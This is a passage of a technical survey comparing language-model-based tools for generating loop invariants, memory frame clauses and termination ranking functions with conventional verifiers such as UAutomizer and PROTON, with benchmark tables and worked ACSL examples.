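| | UAutomizer | 372 | 403 | 411 | 413 |

On LaM4Inv's problems, UAutomizer is far ahead of LaM4Inv after 10 seconds. It solves no more in the next ten minutes, while LaM4Inv catches up, leaving both at 299. LaM4Inv's published score is 309, which would put it ten ahead. The result therefore depends on the time limit and on whose run of LaM4Inv is used. At the longer time limit, the gap is at most ten problems, compared with 90 in LaM4Inv's original evaluation, where the best conventional or neural tool solved 219.

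On Loopy's programs, UAutomizer stays ahead throughout, though its lead at 600 seconds is only ten programs. Loopy's developers measured a larger gap in their own tests, 430 programs to 398.

Fan and colleagues also did not compare LimICE with UAutomizer, CPAchecker or ESBMC. LimICE solved 349 linear problems, against 263 for the best tool they tested that did not use a language model.

Most of LimICE's problems come from LaM4Inv's benchmark, so we can estimate how UAutomizer would have done. On the 313 that Fan and colleagues kept, LimICE solved 312 and the best tool without a language model solved 251. UAutomizer's 299 out of 316 would reduce LimICE's lead from 61 to about 13. This comparison is rough because Fan and colleagues corrected errors and removed trivial problems. It also covers only the easier part of their evaluation. LimICE's largest proportional advantage was on 54 problems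 from a Horn-clause competition, where it solved 37 and the best conventional baseline solved 12. UAutomizer might solve many more than 12 of those problems, but this would need to be tested.

Wu, Barrett and Narodytska's benchmark for LEMUR has the opposite bias. It contains 47 programs that UAutomizer can't solve within 600 seconds, so UAutomizer's score is zero by design. LEMUR solved 19 of them in Wei and colleagues' test, but this doesn't show which tool is better, because nobody chose a matching set of programs that LEMUR can't solve.

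### Which conventional verifier should be the baseline?

Wei and colleagues chose UAutomizer because they regard it as the best conventional verifier. It won the overall ranking for C in SV-COMP 2026, but that ranking also covers memory safety, overflow, termination and concurrency, while most of the invariant benchmarks are about assertions. UAutomizer came sixth among the ranked tools in C.ReachSafety, the category closest to those benchmarks, where the verifier must decide whether a program can reach a forbidden function call.

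The next table uses the detailed results from SV-COMP (2026). Loops is the subcategory of C.ReachSafety closest to the benchmarks in this report, and Hardness contains nearly half of the category's tasks.

| Verifier | C.ReachSafety | Loops | Hardness |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Maximum score* | *23,331* | *1,319* | *13,578* |
| CPAchecker | 12,866 | 793 | 8,628 |
| ESBMC-kind | 11,037 | 731 | 8,718 |
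| Symbiotic | 10,788 | 884 | 2,260 |
| UAutomizer | 8,243 | 852 | 664 |
| VeriAbsL (unranked) | 14,404 | 903 | 11,788 |
| aise | – | 982 | – |

UAutomizer is a reasonable baseline for the Loops tasks but would be a very weak one for the Hardness tasks. On Loops, it scores higher than CPAchecker and ESBMC-kind, the two top-ranked verifiers in C.ReachSafety, but lower than aise and Symbiotic. VeriAbsL was unranked in 2026 because no team supported it, but it outscored the C.ReachSafety winner, so a study that considers only medal winners would miss a strong competitor.

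A verifier's score depends on more than how many programs it solves. A confirmed proof earns two points and a confirmed bug one, while a wrong proof loses 32 points and a false alarm 16. Each of the 14 subcategories in C.ReachSafety counts equally, however many tasks it has. The verifier must also usually supply a witness, a file of evidence that a second tool can check. Beyer and Strejček report that CPAchecker got credit for 8,053 tasks and gave another 365 correct answers whose witnesses no tool confirmed. ESBMC-kind got credit for 7,273 tasks and gave 2,456 unconfirmed correct answers. Most of the studies here count success by correct answers alone, and by that measure ESBMC-kind beats CPAchecker by 9,729 to 8,418.

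Wei and colleagues also ran Quokka with ESBMC in place of UAutomizer. With GPT-5.2, this combination solved 30 more programs than ESBMC alone within 60 seconds and 1 more within 500 seconds, much like the results with UAutomizer.

However, the total number of programs solved fell from 681 to 450 at 60 seconds, and from 710 to 455 at 500 seconds. No upgrade between recent models changed the total as much. Wei and colleagues had focused on programs that UAutomizer can solve, so the drop doesn't show that ESBMC is the weaker verifier.

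It is unclear whether any SV-COMP entrant used a language model. Beyer and Strejček's table of the techniques behind each tool has no column for language models, but it leaves out less common techniques. The competition requires public tool archives and reproducible results, which may discourage entries that depend on a commercial model.

### Programs that UAutomizer misses

The best evidence for language models comes from programs on which a conventional verifier has already failed. UAutomizer failed on all 47 of LEMUR's programs when given 600 seconds. Quokka with GPT-5.2 solved 19 of them within 30 seconds and 24 within 250, while LEMUR with the same model solved 4 and 18. Many of these solutions must therefore have depended on a good guess from the model. The results also weaken the idea that models help only with moderately hard problems.

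LEMUR's developers chose those 47 programs, so Wei and colleagues also drew a random sample of 50 that UAutomizer had failed to solve in 600 seconds. LEMUR solved 12 of them. The sample is small, so the true rate could be well above or below 24%, but it is clearly not zero. In its developers' tests, Loopy also verified 31 programs that UAutomizer did not, and together the two tools verified 461 of 469.

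*LLM Generated Invariants for Bounded Model Checking Without Loop Unrolling* provides similar evidence for ESBMC. Its tool replaces each loop with invariants that a language model has written and a theorem prover has checked. This significantly increased the number of programs ESBMC could verify.

These tests don't establish that the extra programs are beyond conventional methods in general. UAutomizer and ESBMC have different strengths, as their SV-COMP scores show, and a program that one verifier fails on may be easy for another. Wei and colleagues report no results for CPAchecker, Symbiotic or VeriAbsL on the 47 programs or the random 50. Researchers could get a better test set from the SV-COMP tasks that no conventional entrant solved. Even the winner of C.ReachSafety got credit for only 8,053 of 14,375 tasks.

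### Cost

Quokka's time limits apply to elapsed time, not total processor time. For each guess, Quokka makes one model call and runs two UAutomizer processes, so its best-of-8 version runs 16 processes, while the baseline runs one. SV-COMP limits total processor time to 15 minutes per task, so 16 equally active processes would get about 56 seconds each.

A fair comparison would give conventional verifiers the same resources. Someone with 16 processes could run UAutomizer, CPAchecker, ESBMC, Symbiotic and VeriAbsL in parallel without a model. Wei and colleagues compare the price of model calls with solving time across their own configurations, but don't test such a combination. A cheaper way to use a model is to run the conventional verifier first and request invariants only if it fails, as VerIbMC and HornCraft do. The user then pays for model calls only on programs where there is good evidence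 that the calls help.

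## What happens with arrays, pointers and several loops?

Most of the loops so far update a few integers, and their invariants compare those integers. With arrays, an invariant may have to cover every element. With pointers, the proof also depends on which parts of memory a loop can change and which pointers can refer to the same place. In a program with several loops, the proof of one loop often relies on a fact that another loop's invariant must include.

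### Finding the largest element of an array

This C function returns the largest of the n elements of an array. The annotations are in ACSL, Frama-C's annotation language.

```
/*@ requires n > 0;
    requires \valid_read(a + (0 .. n-1));
    assigns \nothing;
    ensures \forall integer k; 0 <= k < n ==> a[k] <= \result;
    ensures \exists integer k; 0 <= k < n && a[k] == \result;
*/
int max(int *a, int n) {
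  int m = a[0];
  int i = 1;
  /*@ loop invariant 1 <= i <= n;
      loop invariant \forall integer k; 0 <= k < i ==> a[k] <= m;
      loop invariant \exists integer k; 0 <= k < i && a[k] == m;
      loop assigns i, m;
  */
  while (i < n) {
    if (a[i] > m) m = a[i];
    i = i + 1;
  }
  return m;
}
```

The `ensures` lines are the postconditions. The first requires that no element is larger than the result, and the second requires that the result is one of the elements. Without the second, a function that always returned the largest possible integer would satisfy the specification. The last two loop invariants are the same conditions applied to the part of the array that the loop has already read.

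The solver can check that the `\forall` invariant is preserved without going through the array. For positions before i, the old invariant gives a[k] ≤ m, and m never decreases. The only new position is i, and the `if` statement ensures that a[i] ≤ m.

Each clause supports a different part of the proof:

| Clause left out | What Frama-C can't prove | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `1 <= i <= n` | The `\exists` postcondition | i could be n + 1, and m could equal a[n], which is outside the array |
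| The `\forall` invariant | The `\forall` postcondition | m could be any element, including the smallest |
| The `\exists` invariant | The `\exists` postcondition | m could be larger than every element |
| `loop assigns i, m` | `assigns \nothing` | Frama-C has to allow for the loop changing anything in memory |

Leaving out `loop assigns` can also break the postconditions, because Frama-C can no longer prove that `a` and `n` are unchanged. A clause that omits a location the loop writes to fails its own check. For example, `loop assigns i` fails here because the loop also writes to `m`.

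### AutoSpec: annotating from the inside out

*Enchanting Program Specification Synthesis by Large Language Models using Static Analysis* (Wen, Cao and colleagues, 2024) describes AutoSpec, which prompts GPT-3.5 to write all these kinds of clause, including contracts for helper functions. AutoSpec first builds a graph of which functions call which, with each loop as a separate node. For a sorting program, the graph might lead from `main` to the sorting function, its outer loop, its inner loop and then a function that swaps two elements. AutoSpec would start with the swap function and work back up to `main`. Each prompt contains the code of one component and the annotations already accepted for the components it uses, so the model can annotate the inner loop without having to analyse the swap function's code again.

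Frama-C checks the model's annotations, and AutoSpec deletes those that fail, much as Loopy does. With nested loops, AutoSpec delays this check until it has annotated the outermost loop, because an inner invariant may mention variables that the outer loop controls. If the annotations don't yet prove the target assertion, AutoSpec asks the model for more, for up to five rounds. For a program that adds three values through pointers, the first round's annotations described the result correctly but didn't state that the function leaves memory unchanged. The second round added `assigns \nothing`, which completed the proof.

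| Benchmark | Programs | AutoSpec | Code2Inv | CLN2INV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frama-C problems: functions, pointers, arrays, loops | 51 | 31 | – | – |
| SyGuS: one loop over integers | 133 | 114 | 73 | 124 |
| OOPSLA-13: single, multiple and nested loops | 46 | 38 | 9 | 0 |
| SV-COMP selection | 21 | 16 | – | – |

AutoSpec verified 199 of the 251 programs, or 79%. More than half of those were SyGuS programs, which have no arrays and on which the older CLN2INV did better. CLN2INV verified none of the 46 OOPSLA-13 programs, partly because its software could read only 19 of them. Wen and colleagues didn't run a full conventional verifier such as UAutomizer.

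On the Frama-C problems, the most relevant test here, AutoSpec verified 12 of the 18 programs in the array categories and 7 of the 8 in the pointer category, but only one of the 8 in a category that includes factorials and sums of digits. When GPT-3.5 annotated each whole program at once, it succeeded on 5 of the 51, or 9 with three solved examples in the prompt. Splitting up the program raised this to 26, a far larger gain than the later rounds of annotation gave.

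AutoSpec also verified six functions from a parser for security certificates, though it verified two of them in only two of five runs. Wen and colleagues chose the functions by hand.

### InvWeaver: tracing a failure to another loop

Working from the inside out has a drawback. When the model annotates an inner loop, it doesn't yet know what the outer loop will need. Wu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *INVWEAVER*, show the problem with a sorting program, simplified here:

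```
up := 1
while up < n do
    down := up
    while down > 0 and a[down] < a[down-1] do
        swap a[down] and a[down-1]
        down := down - 1
    up := up + 1
```

Wu and colleagues call this bubble sort, though most textbooks would call it insertion sort. The outer loop's invariant is that the elements at positions 0 to `up` − 1 are sorted. The inner loop moves the next element down to its place among them.

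A model that looks only at the inner loop might propose the invariant that positions 0 to down − 1 are sorted. This is true and inductive, but it leaves out the elements that the inner loop has already moved past. Frama-C therefore can't prove that the outer invariant is preserved until the inner invariant is changed.

InvWeaver finds connections between loops with a graph whose nodes are the loops and the program's entry and exit. One type of edge records the code that runs between two nodes, and the other records which proofs depend on each other. If one loop follows another, the first loop's invariant must help prove that the second loop's invariant holds on entry. If one loop is inside another, the inner loop's invariant must help prove that the outer loop preserves its own.

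The graph also determines the order in which InvWeaver handles the loops. For nested loops, it starts with the outermost, so that the prompt for an inner loop can include what the outer loop needs. For loops in sequence, it starts with the first and last and works towards the middle.

In the sorting program, repair goes as follows:

1. **Calculate the missing result.** Working backwards from the outer invariant, InvWeaver finds that positions 0 to up must be sorted when the inner loop ends.
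2. **Find the loop to change.** The graph links this requirement to the inner loop. InvWeaver gives the model the inner invariants and the condition under which the loop stops, and asks which loop is responsible and what fact is missing.
3. **Strengthen the inner invariant.** The model adds that positions down to up are sorted. Because the inner loop stops only when down = 0 or a[down] ≥ a[down−1], the two sorted parts then join up.
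4. **Follow the next failure.** The new fact isn't inductive. Take the values 8, 3, 5 with down = 1 and up = 2. Both parts are sorted, but the next swap gives 3, 8, 5. The model therefore adds that no element before `down` is larger than any element after it, up to position `up`. This excludes the bad state, and the proof succeeds.

Houdini would have deleted the fact from step 3 as soon as it failed. InvWeaver instead keeps a failed candidate for several repair attempts. The maximum number of attempts depends on the longest cycle through the candidate's loop in the graph.

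Wu and colleagues tested InvWeaver on 82 programs with more than one loop. They took 24 from older benchmarks and wrote the other 58 themselves, based on the textbook *Introduction to Algorithms*. All the systems that use a language model ran with GPT-5.5.

| System | Older programs (24) | Textbook algorithms (58) | Total (82) |
|---|---|---|---|
| InvWeaver | 24 | 48 | 72 |
| AutoSpec | 18 | 22 | 40 |
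| LaM4Inv | 19 | 17 | 36 |
| LEMUR | 16 | 13 | 29 |
| UAutomizer | 14 | 14 | 28 |

InvWeaver's lead over AutoSpec is large, and it is more convincing because both systems used the same model. The comparison with UAutomizer is harder to interpret, because Wu and colleagues report a ten-second limit for each solver call but no overall time limit, and UAutomizer is the only full conventional verifier in the test. InvWeaver also averaged 257 seconds on the programs it solved, compared with 13 for UAutomizer. The textbook programs came with specifications and helper definitions such as "sorted", so the systems didn't have to invent them.

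InvWeaver solved 68 of 70 programs with one loop. Wu and colleagues report that AutoSpec solved 49, but the figures they give for it on the three sources of programs add up to 58. Their comparison by source also fits 58, so InvWeaver probably solved 10 more than AutoSpec, not the 19 they report.

They also removed parts of the system and repeated the test on all 152 programs.

| Model | Full system | Without graph-guided order | Without tracing failures |
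|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 140 | 117 | 110 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 117 | 80 | 76 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 112 | 93 | 96 |

Both parts help with every model. In the last column, the model still learned which invariants had failed, so feedback alone doesn't explain the gain. Extra attempts could explain some of the gain. With GPT-5.5, the full system averaged 144 seconds per solved program, compared with 36 without tracing, though solving harder programs would also raise the average.

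### AutoFraming: which memory can change, and what must not overlap?

A proof can succeed even though the function's contract leaves out something its callers need to know. Zhou, Luo and Xu (2026), in *AutoFraming*, give the example of a function that adds the first two elements of `buf` and stores the sum through a pointer called `eaten`:

```
*eaten = buf[0];
*eaten = *eaten + buf[1];
```

If `buf` contains 3 and 5, the result should be 8. But if the caller passes the address of `buf[1]` as `eaten`, the first line overwrites the 5 with 3, and the result is 6. Preguss, an earlier system that uses language models to annotate large C programs, wrote a contract that Frama-C fully proved but that allowed this call. The contract correctly listed `*eaten` as the only location that changes, but it lacked the precondition `\separated(buf + (0 .. len-1), eaten)`, which requires that the two regions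 don't overlap.

A function's *frame* is the set of clauses that describe its effects on memory. AutoFraming calculates two kinds of frame clause from the program instead of having the model guess them. It uses the syntax tree, the control flow and the dependencies between values. If two pointers could overlap in a way that changes a value the function writes, AutoFraming adds a `\separated` precondition. For each location the function writes, it adds an `assigns` clause with a `\from` part that lists the inputs the new value depends on. If a loop writes to `A[i]`, AutoFraming uses the loop's bounds to work out the whole range of elements written.

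The language model then writes the rest of the contract, including loop invariants and `loop assigns` clauses, and revises it in response to Frama-C's errors. It may not remove or weaken the calculated clauses. Each revision must also result in a new proof without losing an earlier one.

Zhou and colleagues counted a function as a success if Frama-C reported no missing or incomplete `assigns` clause, proved all the `assigns` and `loop assigns` clauses, and found no mismatch in the listed dependencies.

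| System | Functions from real C systems (84) | Frama-C problems (51) |
|---|---|---|
| AutoFraming, Gemini-2.5-Pro | 78 | 49 |
| AutoFraming, GPT-5.2 | 77 | 48 |
| Preguss | 28 | 41 |
| AutoSpec | – | 23 |

In the ablation, the model succeeded on 53 of the 84 functions without any program analysis or calculated clauses. It succeeded on 54 when it received the results of the analysis but had to turn them into clauses itself. The results therefore barely helped until AutoFraming converted them into ACSL.

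The model can still make verification fail by rewriting a correct clause. For one function, AutoFraming had computed `assigns iv[0..15]`. GPT-5.2 split this into four smaller ranges to match the lines of code, and Frama-C timed out.

These scores measure whether Frama-C accepts the frame clauses, which doesn't directly test whether the `\separated` preconditions are right. Zhou and colleagues note that a precondition could be too strict and rule out harmless calls. They also excluded functions that need recursively defined predicates, the usual way to describe linked lists in ACSL.

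### Linked lists and separation logic

The nodes of a linked list can be anywhere in memory, so no range like `a[0 .. n-1]` covers them. Separation logic, which John Reynolds introduced in the early 2000s, describes such structures with an operator written \*. The formula P \* Q means that memory divides into two parts that don't overlap, one satisfying P and the other Q. A list that starts at x is either empty or a node followed by a separate list:

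$$\mathrm{list}(x) := (x = 0 \land \mathrm{emp}) \lor \exists z.\ \mathrm{store}(x.\mathrm{tail}, z) * \mathrm{list}(z)$$

Here emp means empty memory, and store(x.tail, z) means that the tail field of x contains z. The following loop reverses a list that starts at p:

```
w := 0
v := p
while v ≠ 0 do
    t := v.tail
    v.tail := w
    w := v
    v := t
```

At the top of the loop, w points to the part already reversed and v to the rest. The invariant `list(w) * list(v)` is enough to prove that w ends up pointing to a list. The `*` means that the two lists share no nodes. Without that condition, w and v could point to the same node, and the assignment `v.tail := w` would then make that node its own successor, so the list would never end.

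*Towards General Loop Invariant Generation* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduces LIG-MM, a benchmark for testing invariants of this kind. Its 312 programs use singly and doubly linked lists, trees and hash tables. Of these, 187 come from university coursework and 83 from the Linux kernel, the GNU C library and two small operating systems. The properties to be proved mostly concern memory safety and the shape of the data, such as whether the result is still a list, rather than the values it contains.

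The same paper presents LLM-SE, which runs the loop body symbolically several times and records what memory looks like after each iteration. For list reversal, the description of the reversed part gets one node longer each time. A language model recognises the repeated pattern and replaces it with a predicate for a list segment, and a solver checks the replacement. The model has only 350 million parameters. Liu and colleagues trained it on 200,000 examples they generated by expanding the definitions of such predicates, so nobody had to write invariants for training.

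| System | One attempt | Eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| LLM-SE | 38.8% | 42.9% |
| SLING | 12.8% | 21.8% |
| GPT-4 | 12.5% | 17.7% |
| AutoSpec | 0% | 0% |

SLING is a conventional tool that infers separation-logic invariants from test runs. With eight attempts, LLM-SE solved about twice as many programs as SLING, but SLING's score may be too low. Its published software environment was missing, so Liu and colleagues had to recreate it, and most of SLING's own test programs use function calls instead of loops. AutoSpec solved no programs, mainly because it wasn't designed for this task. Its prompts focus on numerical programs, and Frama-C doesn't implement separation logic.

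ACInv, a different team's system, tries to handle linked structures within ACSL. Liu and colleagues describe it in *Enhancing Automated Loop Invariant Generation for Complex Programs with Large Language Models*. It first prompts the model to define predicates for the program's data structures, such as "this is a valid stack". The model then writes invariants, starting with the innermost loop. Separate sessions of the model judge each invariant, strengthen those that seem correct and weaken or discard the others. In code from the video library FFmpeg, for example, ACInv changed `plane < nb_planes` to `plane <= nb_planes`, because the two variables are equal when the loop ends.

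| System | LIG-MM (227 programs) | Other SV-COMP data structures | FFmpeg | No data structures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACInv, GPT-4o | 31.8% | 46.2% | 35.3% | 74.7% |
| ACInv, GPT-3.5 | 13.9% | 30.7% | 11.8% | 58.9% |
| AutoSpec | 1.6% | 30.8% | 5.9% | 78.6% |
| LLM-SE | 41.9% | – | – | – |

Much of ACInv's advantage over AutoSpec comes from GPT-4o. With GPT-3.5, ACInv still beat AutoSpec on LIG-MM, but it only matched AutoSpec on the SV-COMP programs with data structures and did far worse on programs without them. ACInv's scores are also less reliable than the others in this section, because its developers chose not to validate the final invariants with a deterministic checker.

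In the ACInv paper's list-reversal example, the generated invariant states that lists start at `curr` and `old`. But the program makes these two pointers equal at the end of every iteration, so both facts describe the part of the list not yet reversed. Without a fact about the reversed part, the invariant can't prove that the result is a list.

### Which difficulties have measured progress?

The best evidence of progress comes from programs with several loops. InvWeaver clearly beat older systems that used the same model, and its two main components helped with all three models tested. However, the test has only 82 programs, and InvWeaver's developers wrote most of them. The test also mixes array problems with other difficulties, so we can't tell how much better models have become at writing invariants about all elements of an array.

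AutoFraming's improvement on memory clauses is large, and its main test uses code from real systems. But that test has only 84 functions and doesn't measure how often the contracts rule out harmful calls.

Linked structures have the largest benchmark here but the weakest results. LLM-SE solved fewer than half of the LIG-MM programs, and the general-purpose models tested on them, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, are now old. For arrays, pointers and several loops alike, the studies use UAutomizer, SLING or small research tools as conventional baselines, but not the strongest SV-COMP verifiers for arrays and linked data.

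## Can language models prove that a loop terminates?

To prove that a loop ends, a verifier needs a ranking function, the decreasing measure introduced in the first section. Language models can now write ranking functions for most of the small loops in two public benchmarks, and a verifier can check them. Conventional termination provers also do well on these loops, especially when several are used together, so the models add less than their total scores suggest.

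### Three classes of ranking function

Let s be the program's state at the start of an iteration and s′ the state at the end of it. A *single* ranking function f gives every state an integer, so that each possible iteration satisfies

$$f(s) \ge 0 \quad\text{and}\quad f(s) > f(s')$$

Only the last iteration can take f below zero, so a loop that starts with f = 19 can run at most 20 times.

A termination proof may need an invariant as well as a ranking function. The loop `while x ≠ 0 do x := x - 1` ends if x starts at 0 or above, and the ranking function f = x decreases on every iteration. The proof must also show that f never drops below 0, which requires the invariant x ≥ 0.

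*Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses the following loop to show that one linear function is not always enough. Both variables can start at any integer.

```
while x > 0 do
    x := x - y
    y := y + 1
```

From x = 5 and y = −2, the loop runs seven times:

| Iterations completed | x | y | −y | (y − 1)² + 2x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | −2 | 2 | 19 |
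| 1 | 7 | −1 | 1 | 18 |
| 2 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| 3 | 8 | 1 | −1 | 16 |
| 4 | 7 | 2 | −2 | 15 |
| 5 | 5 | 3 | −3 | 14 |
| 6 | 2 | 4 | −4 | 13 |
| 7 | −2 | 5 | −5 | 12 |

At first x grows, because subtracting a negative y adds to it. Once y is positive, x falls by more each time until the loop stops.

Suppose a linear function f = ax + by + c could prove this. One iteration lowers it by

$$f(x,y) - f(x-y,\;y+1) = ay - b$$

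This must be positive for every y, because any y can occur with a positive x. If a is positive, a sufficiently negative y breaks the condition, and if a is negative, a sufficiently large y does. So a must be 0 and b must be negative. Then f = by + c, which is negative for large enough y even when x is still positive and the loop is still running.

Two linear functions can do the job together. A *multiphase* ranking function is a list (f₁, …, f_k) in which every iteration has some active component i with

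$$f_i(s) \ge 0,\quad f_i(s) > f_i(s'),\quad\text{and}\quad f_j(s) < 0,\; f_j(s') < 0 \;\text{ for all } j < i$$

Each component falls until it is negative and then stays negative while the next one falls. For this loop, (−y, x) works. The first component falls by 1 in every iteration, so it eventually becomes negative. From then on y is at least 1, and x falls until it is no longer positive. In the table, −y is active for the first three iterations and x for the other four.

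A *lexicographic* ranking function is also a list, but all its components must be non-negative at the start of every iteration. Some component must fall, and those before it must stay the same:

$$f_i(s) > f_i(s') \quad\text{and}\quad f_j(s) = f_j(s') \;\text{ for all } j < i$$

Later components can rise when an earlier one falls, as the minutes on a countdown go from 0 back to 59 when the hours drop by one. The list (−y, x) does not qualify, because −y goes below zero while the loop is running. Replacing −y with a component that equals 1 − y while y ≤ 0, and 0 once y is positive, fixes this.

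A single nonlinear function also works. *Feedback & Synthesis in LLM-Assisted Termination Proofs* (Medley and Manolios, 2026) gives the measure (y + 1)² + 2x for a recursive function that is almost this loop with the sign of y reversed. Switching the sign back gives (y − 1)² + 2x, which falls by exactly 1 in every iteration, as the last column shows. Whether a loop is hard therefore depends partly on which formulas a tool can search.

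### Conventional termination provers

Tools can find linear ranking functions with the template method described earlier for invariants. For a loop that adds 1 to i while i < n, take the template ai + bn + c. Each iteration changes its value by a, so setting a = −1 makes it decrease by 1. With b = 1 and c = 0, the function is n − i, which is positive whenever i < n. In 2004, Andreas Podelski and Andrey Rybalchenko published a method that always finds a linear ranking function for a simple linear loop if one exists. Later work added templates for multiphase and lexicographic functions, but the user or tool still has to choose the template and the number of components.

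UAutomizer looks for a termination argument that covers one cycle through the program, then uses automata to find cycles that the argument leaves out. AProVE translates the program into a system of integer transitions and infers bounds on how long the program can run. PROTON builds on a bounded model checker. From about 2021, Mirco Giacobbe and others trained small neural networks on recorded runs of a program so that the network's output falls from each state to the next, and used an SMT solver to check that it does so in every state. Unlike these networks, a language model can also use what it has learned from other programs.

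PROTON won the termination category of SV-COMP in 2026. The table shows scores for the whole category, two of its subcategories, and a set of Linux driver termination tasks from a different category.

| Verifier | C.Termination | Control flow | Heap | Linux drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Maximum score* | *3,734* | *501* | *390* | *257* |
| PROTON | 3,368 | 441 | 352 | 37 |
| UAutomizer | 2,616 | 393 | 168 | 201 |
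| AProVE | 2,077 | 400 | 286 | – |

The three tools have fairly similar scores on the control-flow tasks, which centre on loops and recursion and are the closest to the problems in this section. PROTON's lead does not extend to the Linux drivers, where UAutomizer scores more than five times as much. C.Termination also requires verifiers to identify programs that can run forever, and a ranking function can't show that. Such programs appear in 800 of its 2,146 tasks.

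### Loopy's first results

*Leveraging LLMs for Program Verification* (Kamath, Mohammed and colleagues, 2024) extended Loopy, the system that pools and filters a model's invariants, to prove that loops terminate. The prompt defines the classes of ranking function in ordinary language. The model proposes a ranking function and the invariants needed to support it, and Frama-C checks them.

In one example, a loop runs while x ≥ 0. Each iteration adds either y or z to x, with no way to predict which, then adds z to y and subtracts 1 from z. Loopy found the three-phase ranking function (z, y, x), and Frama-C accepted it. First z falls until it is negative, which makes y fall. Once y is also negative, x falls whether the loop adds y or z.

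On 281 C programs, GPT-4 with a basic prompt solved 49, Loopy solved 181 and UAutomizer solved 236. Loopy solved 19 programs that UAutomizer missed. Li and colleagues later found that 93 of the 281 programs duplicated others in the set, so these counts include repeats.

### RAINFALL: four slots and three checks

Li and colleagues presented RAINFALL in October 2026. It prompts the model to add code and assertions to the program, so that an ordinary verifier can check termination by proving that the assertions always hold. The added code uses *ghost variables*, which exist only for the proof. RAINFALL works as follows:

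1. **Mark four slots.** The model can declare ghost variables before the loop, save the old ranking values at the start of the body, calculate the new values at the end, and then add assertions.
2. **Fill the slots.** The prompt describes lexicographic and multiphase functions and includes solved examples. The model chooses the class and writes the code.
3. **Check that the program is unchanged.** RAINFALL removes the additions and compares the syntax tree of what is left with the original. It also rejects ghost-variable expressions that could have side effects, such as function calls.
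4. **Check that the assertions are complete.** RAINFALL compares them with the full set of conditions for a single, multiphase or lexicographic function.
5. **Prove the assertions.** UAutomizer gets 60 seconds to prove that they hold in every run.
6. **Send feedback.** If any check fails, the next prompt contains the failed program and a diagnosis. RAINFALL makes up to six model calls per program.

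For the loop above, a correct answer looks like this:

```
int old1, old2, new1 = -y, new2 = x;        // slot 1
while (x > 0) {
    old1 = new1;  old2 = new2;              // slot 2
    x = x - y;
    y = y + 1;
    new1 = -y;  new2 = x;                   // slot 3
    //@ assert (old1 >= 0 && old1 > new1)   // slot 4
    //      || (old1 < 0 && new1 < 0
    //          && old2 >= 0 && old2 > new2);
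    //@ assert new2 >= 0 || !(x > 0);
}
```

The first assertion defines a two-phase ranking function. The second requires the loop to stop if the last component becomes negative. Unlike Frama-C in Loopy, UAutomizer can find supporting invariants itself, so the model does not have to write them.

Li and colleagues use this loop to show what each check can catch. In one answer, the model replaces `x = x - y` with `x = x - 1`. The function f = x then proves that the changed loop ends, but not that the original does. Comparing the syntax trees reveals the change.

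In another answer, the first assertion lacks the condition `old2 > new2`. It therefore requires x to be non-negative in the second phase but doesn't require it to fall. The assertions hold for the original loop, and UAutomizer could prove them. But they also hold if the update of x becomes

```
x = (y > 0) ? x + y : x - y;
```

The loop adds y to x when y is positive and subtracts it otherwise. From x = 5 and y = −2, x takes the values 7, 8, 8, 9, 11, 14 and keeps growing, so the loop never ends. Since a loop that runs forever can satisfy the same assertions, proving them doesn't prove termination. RAINFALL rejects the answer before calling UAutomizer and reports the missing condition to the model.

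An answer can also be complete but wrong. If the model proposes (−y, x − 2), UAutomizer finds a counterexample at x = 1 and y = 1. Both components equal −1 there, so neither can be active, but the loop still runs another iteration. After this feedback, the model replaces x − 2 with x, and the proof succeeds.

### Results on 358 terminating programs

Li and colleagues tested RAINFALL on two sets of C programs, one from Loopy's evaluation, with duplicates removed, and one from FreqTerm, a conventional tool that enumerates candidate ranking functions. RAINFALL and Loopy both used DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and every tool had up to 30 minutes per program. The last column is the average time on the programs each tool solved.

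| System | FreqTerm's set (170) | Loopy's set (188) | Total (358) | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAINFALL | 161 | 172 | 333 | 57 |
| Loopy | 150 | 164 | 314 | 201 |
| PROTON | 148 | 163 | 311 | 139 |
| UAutomizer | 116 | 167 | 283 | 8 |
| AProVE | 123 | 159 | 282 | 21 |
| RAINFALL or PROTON | 168 | 178 | 346 | – |

RAINFALL solved more programs than any other tool on both sets. It used the same model as Loopy, so a difference in models does not explain its 19-program lead over Loopy. Loopy verified 87% of its benchmark here, compared with 64% with GPT-4 in 2024. The newer model probably explains much of that increase, though removing duplicates also changed the benchmark.

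RAINFALL's lead over UAutomizer depends heavily on the set of programs. It is 45 programs ahead on FreqTerm's set but only five ahead on Loopy's, where UAutomizer also beats Loopy by three. The two sets share some programs, which Li and colleagues kept in both, so the total counts them twice.

RAINFALL has a large advantage over each conventional tool but a small one over several combined. Only four of its 161 proofs on FreqTerm's set were for programs that AProVE, UAutomizer, FreqTerm and ddlTerm had all missed. These four tools together therefore proved at least 157 of the 170 programs, even without PROTON. One of them, ddlTerm, learns loop bounds from data and needs programs that someone has prepared by hand.

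Of the four extra programs, one needed a lexicographic ranking function with four components, three of which use maximums, and two others needed two-phase and three-phase functions. The fourth had a single linear ranking function, N − x + 4 − 4z. AProVE and ddlTerm ran out of time on that program and UAutomizer ran out of memory, so a conventional search can fail even when a simple ranking function exists.

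All 358 programs have one loop and terminate. Li and colleagues suggest that existing methods could reduce nested and multiple loops to single ones, but they leave this to future work. RAINFALL can output only "terminates" or "unknown", so it would solve none of the 800 non-terminating tasks in SV-COMP.

Li and colleagues also ignore integer overflow. The loop `while (x <= n) x = x + 1` has the ranking function n − x if x and n are mathematical integers. If they are unsigned 32-bit integers and n has the largest possible value, the condition is always true, so the loop never ends. A complete termination proof for such a program would have to rule out this case separately.

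### Which parts of RAINFALL matter?

The ablations use FreqTerm's 170 programs.

| Version | Programs proved |
|---|---|
| One answer, no solved examples | 140 |
| One answer, with solved examples | 145 |
| Up to six answers, told only that the last one failed | 155 |
| Up to six answers, with a diagnosis but without the failed program | 159 |
| Full RAINFALL | 161 |

More attempts with minimal feedback added ten programs, and detailed diagnoses added at most another six. Keeping the failed program in the prompt added only two. Li and colleagues report a single figure for each version, so chance could explain the smaller differences.

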